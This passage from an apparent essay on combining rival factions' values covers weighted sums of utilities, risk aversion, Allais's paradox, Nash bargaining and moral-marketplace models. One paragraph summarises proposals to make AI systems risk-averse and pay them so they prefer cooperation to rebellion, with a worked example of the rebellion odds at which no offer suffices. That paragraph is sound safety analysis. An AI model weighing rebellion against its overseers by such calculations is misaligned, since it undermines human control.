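When h is 4 and k is 1, the weights are (0.25, 1), because knowledge is scarce. When h is 1 and k is 4, they are (1, 0.25). Under this second set of weights, 0.1 more happiness should add 0.1 to utility, and it adds 0.098. But 3 more units of happiness should add 3, and they add only √16 − √4 = 2.

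The parties could therefore take small steps and recalculate the weights after each one. But each faction's vector would then depend on the state of the world as well as on the faction's values. The angle between (0.25, 1) and (1, 0.25) is about 62 degrees, so an observer who compared the two vectors might think the faction had changed its mind. Small steps also fail at thresholds. With 450 animals left and 500 needed, the weight on one more animal is zero, so the parties would never take the first step.

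Larger changes can be safe when most of what a faction cares about stays the same. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove this for several theories about the value of populations. One is average utilitarianism, which judges a world by its average welfare. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add 1,000 people with a welfare of 1.5. The averages are 2 and about 1.45, so raising welfare is better. Now suppose there are also 10,000 people whom the choice does not affect, with an average welfare of 0. The averages become about 0.020 and 0.144, so adding people is better. Total welfare also favors adding people, by 1,600 to 200.

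Tarsney and Thomas show that with a large enough unaffected population, average utilitarianism ranks options by adding up how far each person's welfare is above or below that population's average. By their formula, 43 unaffected people are enough in this example. Several egalitarian theories also become additive in this way, and the value of adding a person at each welfare level comes from a rate of change, as with √(hk).

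The method requires knowing how well off the unaffected population is. Tarsney and Thomas argue that this population is far larger than present-day humanity, partly because it includes all the animals that have ever lived. Even so, the approximation is least reliable for a decision as large as Tomasik's, where the factions are deciding how to use everything humanity could reach.

### Adding utilities instead of vectors

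The other repair is to stop using value vectors and add the factions' utilities, whatever their shape, which Harsanyi's theorem permits. The sum can then include square roots, products, thresholds and the formula for days survived, and it handles large changes as well as small ones.

The parties have to supply much more information, though. A value vector for four dimensions has four numbers. If each dimension has ten levels, a faction with no simple formula for its values would have to rate 10,000 combinations. The parties also can't find common ground by adding weights and seeing which disputes cancel, because two factions may agree about knowledge when it is scarce and disagree when it is plentiful. They still need a common scale, which some utility curves make harder to set. A faction with logarithmic utility assigns minus infinity to an outcome with no resources, so no rule can set its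 worst outcome to 0 and its best to 100.

Sacred values fit into this sum only if the utilities apply to whole deals, including who offered what in exchange. The village could then give the grove with a cash payment a lower utility than the grove without one. But its utilities would be little help in predicting which new offers it might accept.

Neither repair works for a faction with strong lexical priorities, such as one that puts preventing torture before everything else. This faction has no finite rate at which it would trade torture against discomfort, so small steps do not help. It would also reject even the smallest increase in the probability of torture in return for any relief of discomfort. That violates the axiom that preferences do not jump suddenly when probabilities change slightly, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to this faction.

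The parties could try adding lists instead of numbers. Tarsney and Thomas mention that a theory which always puts the worst-off person first can be written as a sum if each person's contribution is a list. But a second faction with an ordinary utility must decide which entry to put it in. If the second faction's utility goes in the second entry, the first faction gets its way whenever torture is at stake, even if it has a thousandth of the power. If that utility goes in the first entry, it trades off against torture at a finite rate, which the first faction rejects, and the first faction's concern about discomfort counts only as a tie-breaker. The parties could also replace the priority with a very large finite weight, but the first faction would have to accept that enough relief from discomfort could justify torture, which it denies.

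## When the parties dislike risk

A value vector also leaves out how a faction feels about risk. A dot product gives the same score to a guaranteed half of the resources as to an even chance of getting all or none of them, but many factions would much rather have the guaranteed half.

The parties' attitude to risk matters when the alternative to a compromise is a fight. Suppose again that the paperclip maximiser has a 2/3 chance of winning everything and the staple maximiser a 1/3 chance, and that fighting uses up no resources. Tomasik notes that if their aims are completely incompatible and neither minds risk, a guaranteed split in the same proportions leaves neither better off than fighting would.

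### What certainty is worth

The split becomes attractive if each side's utility is the square root of its share of the resources. The last column of the table gives the guaranteed share that each side would find just as good as fighting.

| Side | Utility of fighting | Utility of the 2/3 to 1/3 split | Certain share as good as fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
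| Staple maximiser | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Together, the two sides need only 56% of the resources to be as well off as they would be in a fight. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives the paperclip side between 44% and 89%.

As before, the power-weighted sum of these utilities is highest when the paperclip side gets 80%, which is within that range. The sum's maximum falls within the corresponding range for any balance of power. If the sides' chances of winning are *p* and *q*, and these are also their weights, maximizing the sum gives them shares of *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²) and *q*²/(*p*² + *q*²). They would accept shares of *p*² and *q*², respectively, instead of fighting. Since *p*² + *q*² is less than 1, both get more than they would accept. With linear utilities, the weighted sum gave the weaker side nothing.

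Tomasik compares the gain from certainty to insurance. A homeowner will pay more than her average loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, and an insurance company can take the risk because one house matters little to it. Both benefit, although only the homeowner dislikes risk. Similarly, if the paperclip side had linear utility and the staple side had square-root utility, the paperclip side would need 67% of the resources and the staple side 11%, leaving 22% for them to share.

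The gain is largest for someone who wants very little, such as Tomasik's egoist, who wants one lasting copy of herself. If her chance of winning everything is one in a billion, fighting is worth almost nothing to her. With a compromise, she gets the copy as long as the others keep to it, and the probability of that might be 90%. Tomasik suggests that egoists could bargain in groups, as people do for group insurance, to avoid negotiating separately.

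Tomasik credits Carl Shulman with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argued that nearly all goals an AI system might have would make it risk-averse about resources. It would then prefer a credible offer of cooperation to conflict, unless it was very confident of winning. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) builds on this idea and proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse and paying them for their work. In its main example, an AI's utility for *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). The AI thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of success, and that there is a 51% chance people would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. With linear utility, it would want more than half of all the resources in the universe, even if it were sure of being paid.

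In this example, whether the AI accepts a deal also depends on how much it trusts the promise of payment. Its utility can never exceed 1, so a promise with a 51% chance of being kept is worth at most 0.51 to it, however large the payment. If its chance of winning were 52%, no offer would be enough. Very strong risk aversion can also be a problem, because an AI might then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

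### Factions that prefer a gamble

Some factions might prefer risk. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If *M* is all the available matter, an even chance of getting it all is worth *M*²/2 to this agent, while a guaranteed half is worth only (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4. The agent would give up its even chance only for a guaranteed share of at least about 71% of the matter, since 0.71² is about 0.5.

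A rival with linear utility and the same chance of winning would want at least 50%, so no division could satisfy both. If the rival instead had square-root utility, it would settle for 25%. A deal is then barely possible, because the first party's 71% and the rival's 25% add up to 96%.

If both sides have increasing returns, neither wants to divide the matter, but they can avoid a fight by tossing a coin for all of it. With equal weights, the sum *x*² + (1 − *x*)² is highest when one side gets everything. But as with the town's hospital, a fair coin scores no higher on this sum than giving everything to one side. Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

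### Two meanings of risk aversion

In all these examples, each party maximises expected utility, and its attitude to risk comes from the curvature of its utility function. A weighted sum of utilities can include that curvature, but a sum of value vectors cannot. People also use "risk aversion" for an attitude that no utility function can represent. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, mention a view that only this second attitude should be called risk aversion.

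The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In one version, a person makes two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $2 million.

She might well take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2 million in the second. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $2 million. If she maximises expected utility, her first choice means 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(2) + 0.01u(0), and her second means 0.11u(1) is less than that sum. No utility function, however curved, can satisfy both conditions. Her choices violate independence, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem.

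Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) uses a theory that permits such choices. In this theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*) that depends on the probability *p* of getting at least that much. Nebel explains in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism* that ordinary expected utility is a special case, which in this notation is *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person might instead use *r*(*p*) = *p*².

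Suppose this cautious person values each million equally, at 1. The first gamble gives her a 99% chance of at least one million and a 10% chance of a second, so it scores 0.99² + 0.10² ≈ 0.99, just below the certain million's score of 1. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11² ≈ 0.012, and the 10% chance of $2 million scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. She therefore takes the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $2 million in the second, which matches both of Allais's choices.

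A faction could therefore keep its linear value vector and describe its attitude to risk separately. In an all-or-nothing contest, a faction with linear utility and *r*(*p*) = *p*² behaves exactly like an ordinary faction with square-root utility. For example, both would trade a one-third chance of everything for a guaranteed ninth. The difference between the two descriptions matters when the parties want to add their values together.

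### Adding values without expected utility

Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum assumes that every individual and the group maximise expected utility. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, asks what happens under weaker assumptions, when people may not know the probabilities of different states of the world. An option in his model gives a lottery with known probabilities in each state. He assumes:

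1. Each individual and the group can rank all options consistently, with no sudden jumps.
2. For each individual and for the group, an option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. If it is also better in some state, it is better overall.
3. Each individual and the group satisfy independence for lotteries with known probabilities.
4. For each individual, there are two lotteries that she ranks differently and that leave everyone else indifferent.
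5. The group respects unanimity, in the same sense as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Zuber proves that these conditions can all hold only if every individual maximises expected utility and assigns the same probabilities to the states. The group must then maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If even one individual does not maximise expected utility, aggregation is impossible.

An example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose an unexplored seabed contains metal that is good for either paperclips or staples, but not both. Under a risky deal, the side that can use the metal gets a utility of 100 and the other gets 0. Under a safe deal, each gets 40 whatever the metal is. Each side thinks the chance that it can use the metal is between 25% and 75%, and judges every deal by its lowest expected utility in that range. For each side, the risky deal has a lowest expected utility of 25, so both prefer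 the safe one.

With equal weights, however, the two sides' risks cancel, so the risky deal totals 100 whichever metal turns up, while the safe deal totals 80. The second assumption therefore requires the group to choose the risky deal, but unanimity requires the safe one. Other weights do not help, because the amounts can be changed to recreate the conflict. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, likewise found that parties of this kind cannot combine their preferences even if they consider the same range of probabilities.

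Zuber's theorem covers people who dislike unknown probabilities, but it does not directly cover Allais's choices, which violate the third assumption. In *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis* (2004), Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin study a broader range of preferences. They require the group to respect unanimity both before and after the uncertainty is resolved. They obtain three impossibility results when people's probabilities are subjective and can vary.

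Blackorby and colleagues find that a sum can still work under some departures from expected utility if everyone, including the observer who ranks options for the group, has the same probabilities. Individuals may, for instance, follow some versions of prospect theory or of anticipated utility, an early relative of Buchak's theory. The group must then use a weighted sum of transformed utilities. Under a further condition on individual preferences, it must use a weighted sum of the utilities themselves.

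McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) show in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that something like Harsanyi's result can hold without the expected utility axioms. But they assume a single ranking of how good every prospect is for every person, and rival factions have no such ranking.

One way out that Zuber discusses is to give up the second assumption for the group. This seems easier for rival factions than for an impartial planner. Whichever metal turns up, one side will wish they had chosen the risky deal, but the other will be glad they didn't. The sides could each score every deal as a whole by their own standards and then add their scores, which gives 25 + 25 = 50 for the risky deal and 40 + 40 = 80 for the safe one. But this procedure is inconsistent over time. Once a survey identifies the metal, the risky deal scores 100 and the safe one 80, so the sides would have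 to commit in advance.

### Whose attitude to risk the group should use

The parties may also differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose Ann is risk-averse about her own welfare, Bob likes taking risks with his, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. A group must choose between two policies.

| Policy | Welfare if it rains | Welfare if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 10, Bob 5 | Ann 0, Bob 5 |
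| Second | Ann 5, Bob 10 | Ann 5, Bob 0 |

Both prefer the second policy, because it gives Ann certainty and Bob a gamble. Yet in either kind of weather, the two policies produce the same pair of welfare levels and differ only in who gets which. If the group doesn't care who gets which, it must consider the policies equally good, even though both people prefer the second. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, reviews several such results and argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means giving up the idea that only welfare matters in judging outcomes.

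Fleurbaey and Zuber show that a similar conflict arises in comparing how well off two people are. No ranking satisfies all three principles they would like to hold. The first is that an option at least as good in every state should be at least as good overall. The second is that the comparison should respect each person's own preferences between gambles. The third is that attitudes to risk should not matter when there is no risk. Together, the first and third imply that a person's attitude to risk never affects how well off she is, which conflicts with the second.

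Harsanyi's sum violates the third principle because it uses each party's own utility curve even for choices without risk. In the earlier case of two equally weighted factions, one with linear utility and one with square-root utility, maximising the sum gave three quarters of the resources to the linear faction. Even if that faction already had 60%, moving resources to it from the poorer one would therefore increase the sum. *Fair Utilitarianism* proposes scaling utilities differently, so that a transfer from rich to poor always counts as an improvement.

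A second answer is to give the group its own attitude to risk that reflects its members' attitudes. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, assumes that individuals and the group maximise expected utility, that the group respects unanimity, and that it becomes more risk-averse whenever all its members do. Together, these conditions imply that one person's preferences between gambles decide every group choice, as long as people's rankings of risk-free outcomes stay the same.

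The weighted sum fails Hayashi's last condition. Suppose two people have linear utilities and equal weight. The group then prefers a guaranteed (9, 1) to a gamble with a 95% chance of (4.5, 4.5) and a 5% chance of (0, 0), by 10 to 8.55. If both people become more risk-averse, with square-root utilities, the group prefers the gamble, by about 4.03 to 4. Because its members dislike risk more, the group is more averse to inequality, and so more willing to gamble on an equal outcome.

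Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, suggests using the members' average attitude to risk. He argues that utility combines a person's welfare with her attitude to risks in welfare, and that Harsanyi's utilitarianism overrides that attitude by making society neutral towards such risks. An average treats everyone's attitude impartially, but rival factions would find it hard to accept. A cautious faction would have to evaluate its own prospects more boldly than it wants to, and could reject a deal that looks good only under the average attitude.

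Like Harsanyi, Buchak imagines an observer choosing for everyone with an equal chance of being each person, but she gives this observer the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. If that attitude is *r*(*p*) = *p*² and there are two people, the worse off gets a weight of 3/4 and the better off 1/4, whoever they are. A distribution of (2, 2) then scores 2, while (4, 0) scores 1.

Nebel objects that this method can go against the unanimous preferences of rational people and can recommend options that guarantee a worse distribution. The first problem arises if Ann and Bob are both neutral about risk and can choose between a certain 1.2 each and a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Each expects 2 from the toss, so both prefer it. The cautious observer scores the toss at 0.25 × 4 = 1, and so imposes the certain 1.2.

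Finally, the group could let each party judge its own risks and then compare the results without referring to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe this method, which replaces each gamble with its *certainty equivalent*, the certain amount that the person considers equally good. The method respects each party's preferences but gives up Fleurbaey and Zuber's first principle. Suppose one person has square-root utility and an even chance of $4 or $100, while another has linear utility and an even chance of $2 or $80. The first gets more in either state, but the method counts her as worse off because her certainty equivalent is $36 and the second person's is $41.

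For the paperclip and staple maximisers, certainty equivalents give a clear reason to avoid a fight but no good way to divide the resources. With square-root utilities and equal weights, the contest scores 0.44 + 0.11 = 0.56, while every certain division scores 1. If the paperclip side has twice the weight, the total is again highest when that side gets everything.

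## Bargaining as the alternative to a weighted sum

The paperclip and staple maximisers can gain from a deal even if neither minds risk, provided one can help the other. In Tomasik's second version of the case, staples can be designed to hold paperclips. The staple maximiser would not normally fill its staples with paperclips, but it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Paperclips can't be designed to hold staples, so the paperclip maximiser can't make a similar offer. Tomasik concludes that the compromise then depends on bargaining leverage as well as power.

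Suppose the resources together make one unit of either product, and each unit of staples can hold half a unit of paperclips without using more resources. If the parties make *y* units of staples and fill them, they have 1 − *y* + *y*/2 = 1 − *y*/2 units of paperclips. If they fight, the paperclip side has a 2/3 chance of winning everything, and if the staple side wins, it leaves its staples empty. Fighting therefore gives an average of 2/3 of a unit of paperclips and 1/3 of a unit of staples. Both sides prefer any deal that produces between 1/3 and 2/3 of a unit of filled staples to fighting.

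The 2:1 weighted sum gives no basis for choosing among these deals, because 2(1 − *y*/2) + *y* equals 2 for every *y*. If the staples hold slightly less than half a unit, the sum is highest with no staples, and if they hold slightly more, it is highest with only staples.

### The Nash solution

The usual alternative starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no compromise. Here it is (2/3, 1/3). Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the feasible outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point,

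(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point and neither gain may be negative. For the two maximisers, the product is (1/3 − *y*/2)(*y* − 1/3). It is zero when *y* is 1/3 or 2/3 and largest halfway between them, at *y* = 1/2. The sides therefore divide the resources equally and end up with 3/4 of a unit of paperclips and 1/2 of a unit of staples.

The table shows the amounts of paperclips and staples under both rules as the staples' capacity changes.

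| Paperclips held per unit of staples | 2:1 weighted sum | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.44) |
| 0.5 | tie | (0.75, 0.50) |
| 0.6 | (0.60, 1) | (0.77, 0.58) |

In the last row, the weighted sum gives all the resources to staples. The paperclip side then gets 0.6, less than the 0.67 it expects from fighting, although it has twice the power. The Nash solution changes gradually and never leaves either side worse off than a fight would.

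The staple side's leverage depends on its willingness to withhold a favour it could do without losing anything. If everyone knew that the staple side would fill its staples after winning a fight, the paperclip side would expect 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 from fighting. The disagreement point (5/6, 1/3) would then be on the Pareto frontier, so the staple side would have nothing left to offer in exchange for concessions.

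### Why a product

Nash did not simply assume that multiplying gains was fair. He started from conditions that a bargain between two rational and equally skilled people should meet, and proved that only the product rule meets them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them as four axioms:

1. **Pareto optimality.** No feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
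2. **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
3. **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change the outcome.
4. **Contraction independence.** If some options become unavailable, but the chosen outcome and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

The proof also assumes that the parties can use lotteries, so any weighted average of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. By the third axiom, we can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome then has a total above 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small enough probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1. We can therefore put the feasible set inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger set,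 the first two axioms select (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, the fourth axiom selects it there too.

Scale invariance removes the need for a common scale, which the weighted sum requires. Nash's own example illustrates this with two people who barter without money. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box, and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, they would gain 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

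If we multiply all Jack's utilities by ten, every product is ten times larger, so the same trade still has the largest product. Maximizing the equally weighted sum, however, would now mean that Jack keeps his toy, knife and hat and takes all of Bill's goods. Either of them could have the pen, which would be worth 10 to each.

The fourth axiom is the most disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the objection that a party's best possible outcome may reasonably affect what it settles for, even if nobody expects that outcome to happen. Some rival rules omit the axiom for this reason.

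### The ecologists and the welfarists

Tomasik applies the Nash solution to his two factions, using the same frontier as before, *D* = 100 − *A*²/100, where *A* is the welfarists' utility and *D* the ecologists'. He now gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, so the disagreement point is *A* = 20 and *D* = 80. The product of gains is

(*A* − 20)(20 − *A*²/100).

The product is largest where its slope is zero, so 20 + 0.4*A* − 0.03*A*² = 0. The positive solution is *A* = 33.3, which gives *D* = 88.9. In Tomasik's table, which goes up in steps of 2, the largest product is at about (34, 88).

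A sum weighted by power, 0.2*A* + 0.8*D*, is highest at *A* = 12.5 and *D* = 98.4. The welfarists expect 20 from fighting, which is more than the 12.5 they would get here, so they would refuse this outcome unless someone forced them to accept it.

The Nash outcome is on the frontier, so it must also maximise some weighted sum. The frontier's slope there is −33.3/50 = −2/3, so the weights are 0.4 for the welfarists and 0.6 for the ecologists. More generally, each party's weight is proportional to the *other* party's gain. The welfarists gain 13.3 and the ecologists 8.9, so the welfarists' weight is 8.9/(13.3 + 8.9) = 0.4. These weights result from the bargain and would change with the frontier or the disagreement point. Anyone who took them as a measure of the factions' power would think the welfarists twice as strong as they are.

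Bargaining achieves less when there are few options. In the case where villagers and mill owners had to choose between building a dam and removing a weir, the villagers expect −0.5 from a fight and the mill owners expect 3.5. A lottery with a 25% chance of removing the weir and a 75% chance of building the dam gives them the same values, and no other mixture of the two actions is better for both. The lottery is therefore the Nash solution, but its only advantage over fighting is that it avoids the cost of the fight. It is still better for the villagers than the power-weighted sum, which chose the dam and left them with −2.

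### Two places for power

In these calculations, a faction's power affects only the disagreement point. Power can also enter as an exponent. Kıbrıs describes *weighted* Nash rules, which maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and measure each party's bargaining power. These rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. The table compares the two uses of power for the maximisers, with staples that hold half a unit, and for the 80–20 contest between the ecologists and welfarists.

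| Where power enters | Paperclips, staples | Welfarists, ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point only | (0.75, 0.50) | (33.3, 88.9) |
| Exponents only, disagreement worth 0 to both | (0.67, 0.67) | (33.3, 88.9) |
| Both | (0.78, 0.44) | (26.2, 93.1) |

If the paperclip side's power is represented only as an exponent, that side gets no more than it expects from a fight, and the staple side takes the whole gain from agreeing. The two ways of representing power gave matching results for the welfarists and ecologists only by coincidence. At even odds, the welfarists get 60.8 when power sets the disagreement point and 57.7 when it sets the exponents.

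The right choice depends on what "power" means. The chance of winning a war determines what happens without a deal, so it belongs in the disagreement point. Patience or bargaining skill could justify an exponent. Using the chance of winning in both places, as in the last row, counts it twice.

Exponents do solve one problem, which is that a group can gain by splitting in two. If the welfarists form two organisations with identical aims, and each has its own factor in the product, the product contains the welfarists' gain squared. Their utility at the Nash solution then rises from 33.3 to 37.0, although nobody's strength or values have changed. If the two organisations must share the original exponent, the outcome stays the same, because *x*^α × *x*^β = *x*^(α+β).

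Attitudes to risk also affect a party's share. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff the country will charge on European goods while it prepares to join. The tariff *t* runs from 0 to 1, and both sides get a utility of 0 if talks fail. If the Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, they settle on 1/2. If the country is more risk-averse, with a utility of √*t*, they settle on 1/3. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds the same tendency in a different model, where greater toughness raises the risk that talks break down. A cautious faction therefore accepts a smaller share in exchange for the certainty of a compromise.

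### A marketplace of moral theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues use bargaining to improve on proportional division for a person who is uncertain between moral theories. In their *moral marketplace*, each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares or make contracts with one another. The Nash solution selects the contract, and the disagreement point is the outcome if each representative spends its share without a contract. When no contract would benefit both sides, as in the choice between deworming and soup kitchens, the result is proportional division.

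Their Procreation case shows why contracts matter. Jane is giving away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating anyone is gravely wrong. One charity would help people have more children, another would provide contraception, and a third would supply bed nets against malaria. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these values:

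- total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*.

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite charity, the effects cancel and the result scores 0 on both theories. The product of gains is therefore 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is largest when *m* is 1. Jane should give everything to the malaria charity, which scores 3 on each theory, although neither ranks it first.

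With equal weights, these two formulas sum to 6*m*, so the weighted sum also selects malaria. The two rules give different results if Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism. Acting separately then scores 4 for the utilitarian side and −4 for its rival, so the utilitarian side will no longer accept a score of 3. The Nash solution gives about 34% to fertility and 66% to malaria, with scores of about 5.4 and −1.4. The weighted sum is 4*f* − 4*c* + 3*m*, so it gives everything to fertility.

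*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), which presents an earlier version of the idea, suggests that a deal may fail when one side is much richer. A theory with £1,000 might rather let a rival with £1 slightly counteract its work than give up its favourite cause. This is a problem only if the compromise has to cover all the money. Otherwise, the two sides could agree to each redirect £1 to a cause that both consider nearly as good as their own.

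Like proportional division, the marketplace limits fanaticism, because multiplying one theory's scores by a million doesn't change the Nash solution. Someone who thinks high stakes should sometimes override low credence will consider this a defect.

Plant admits that bargaining makes it harder to explain why a person should study moral philosophy. If study is likely to shift some of her credence from one theory to another, the representative of the theory that would lose resources has a reason to oppose it, even though she might learn which theory is right. Rival factions can have the same motive to suppress evidence.

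Another difficulty arises if one theory ranks all outcomes equally. Its gain is always zero, so the product is zero for every option. Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that the rule then gives almost no guidance. In a weighted sum, an indifferent theory has no effect. People can negotiate without a party that doesn't care, but the formula needs an extra rule to leave out an indifferent theory.

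### The choice of a disagreement point

Two armies can estimate what would happen if their talks failed, but moral theories do not really negotiate, so there is no such fact about them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three substitutes: the worst available outcome by each theory's standards, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it, and the result of doing nothing. The marketplace's division of property is a fourth possibility.

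The choice of disagreement point can decide the outcome. Abdullah, the grant-maker who was uncertain whether animals count, could set it at each theory's worst score among the options on the Pareto frontier. That gives (10, 0), with the all-species score first. Disease eradication then wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, while cash transfers and vegan leaflets each have a product of 0. If he also includes the rat experiments when finding the worst scores, the disagreement point becomes (−50, 0), and cash transfers beat disease eradication by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585.

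The same reversal occurred when the weighted sum used equal ranges. Nash's fourth axiom does not prevent it, because that axiom applies only if the disagreement point stays fixed. So the parties do not need a common scale, thanks to scale invariance, but some of the old difficulty returns when they choose where to measure gains from.

### Choices taken singly or together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection is that the result of bargaining depends on how we divide a person's choices. In their example, Jenny can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The table shows the value of each combination under both theories, with the utilitarian value first.

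| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The utilitarian theory gives most weight to the money, and the common-sense theory gives most weight to the killing. If Jenny considers both choices together, she can follow each theory on the issue to which it gives more weight. With a disagreement point of (−10, −10), letting two die and reducing extinction risk gives the highest available product of gains, 19 × 19 = 361.

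If she considers the choices separately, she has only two options each time, and the theories rank them in opposite orders. The Nash solution is then a fair coin toss for each choice, so all four combinations are equally likely and the average value is 0 by both theories instead of 9. She may even end up killing one person and supporting the homeless, the combination that both theories rank below letting two die and reducing extinction risk.

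A weighted sum on a fixed common scale gives the same answer whether the two choices are made together or separately, as long as the value of one does not depend on the other. In the table, letting two die loses 1 on the utilitarian theory and gains 19 on the common-sense one, whatever Jenny does with the money. But a sum that equalises the theories' ranges separately within each decision would lose the same information about stakes as separate bargains do.

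Considering every choice in a lifetime at once would solve the problem in principle, but nobody can do that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that any smaller set of choices seems arbitrary. Plant replies that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. For instance, a student torn between AI safety and global poverty might choose a career in one and donate to the other, a deal she could miss if she considered career and donations separately.

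Kaczmarek and colleagues gave a more precise reply in 2025, that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both matters at once, so she should treat them as one choice, but she can't settle the rest of her life today. This gives the right answer in her case and is less arbitrary than choosing a bundle by its results. But they do not say exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan. On their view, two people with the same values and opportunities might also have to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

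Two factions in a legislature may trade a vote on taxes for one on forests if both come up this year. If the forest vote is ten years away, the faction that gives way first needs some assurance that the other will keep its promise. The deals they can make therefore depend on enforcement as well as on what they can plan.

### Coin tosses and independence

The product rule can recommend splitting a budget even when utilities are linear. Suppose James has a fixed sum to give to a poverty charity or an animal charity, and he has equal credence in two theories, one favouring each charity. Each theory's utility is the share of the money that goes to the charity it favours, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). An even split has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while giving everything to one charity has a product of 0.

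But tossing a coin for the whole budget also gives each theory an expected score of 0.5, so it ranks equally with splitting under the rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If they are right, the Nash rule recommends splitting but doesn't capture why people find it attractive.

The objection is weaker for factions than for moral theories. If factions dislike gambles and have square-root utilities, the rule favors the split. A faction with linear utility has no reason to object to the coin toss. But a moral theory's utilities are supposed to come from the theory, so James cannot adjust them to suit his own feelings about gambling.

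In the same example, the product rule violates independence, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem. The rule ranks giving everything to poverty and giving everything to animals equally, since both have a product of 0. Independence requires a lottery between them to rank equally with both, but its product is 0.25. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that differs from maximising an expected sum must break one of the axioms of expected utility.

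Some people will welcome the violation. In Diamond's case of one indivisible good and two people, tossing a coin had no advantage under the weighted sum, but it ranks above giving the good to either person outright under the product rule, for the same reason as in James's case. The drawback is that the parties must commit themselves to the result. If the coin favours A and they apply the rule again, giving the good to A has a product of 0 and another toss has a product of 0.25, so they should toss again after every result and would never hand over the good.

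Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of maximising an expected sum. The published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, instead finds bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Both conclusions concern one person's moral uncertainty, not bargains between factions.

### Threats

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases where neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. In its example, if Bill and Jack fail to agree on a trade, each keeps his own things. Rival factions can often harm each other, and Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations where threats play a role.

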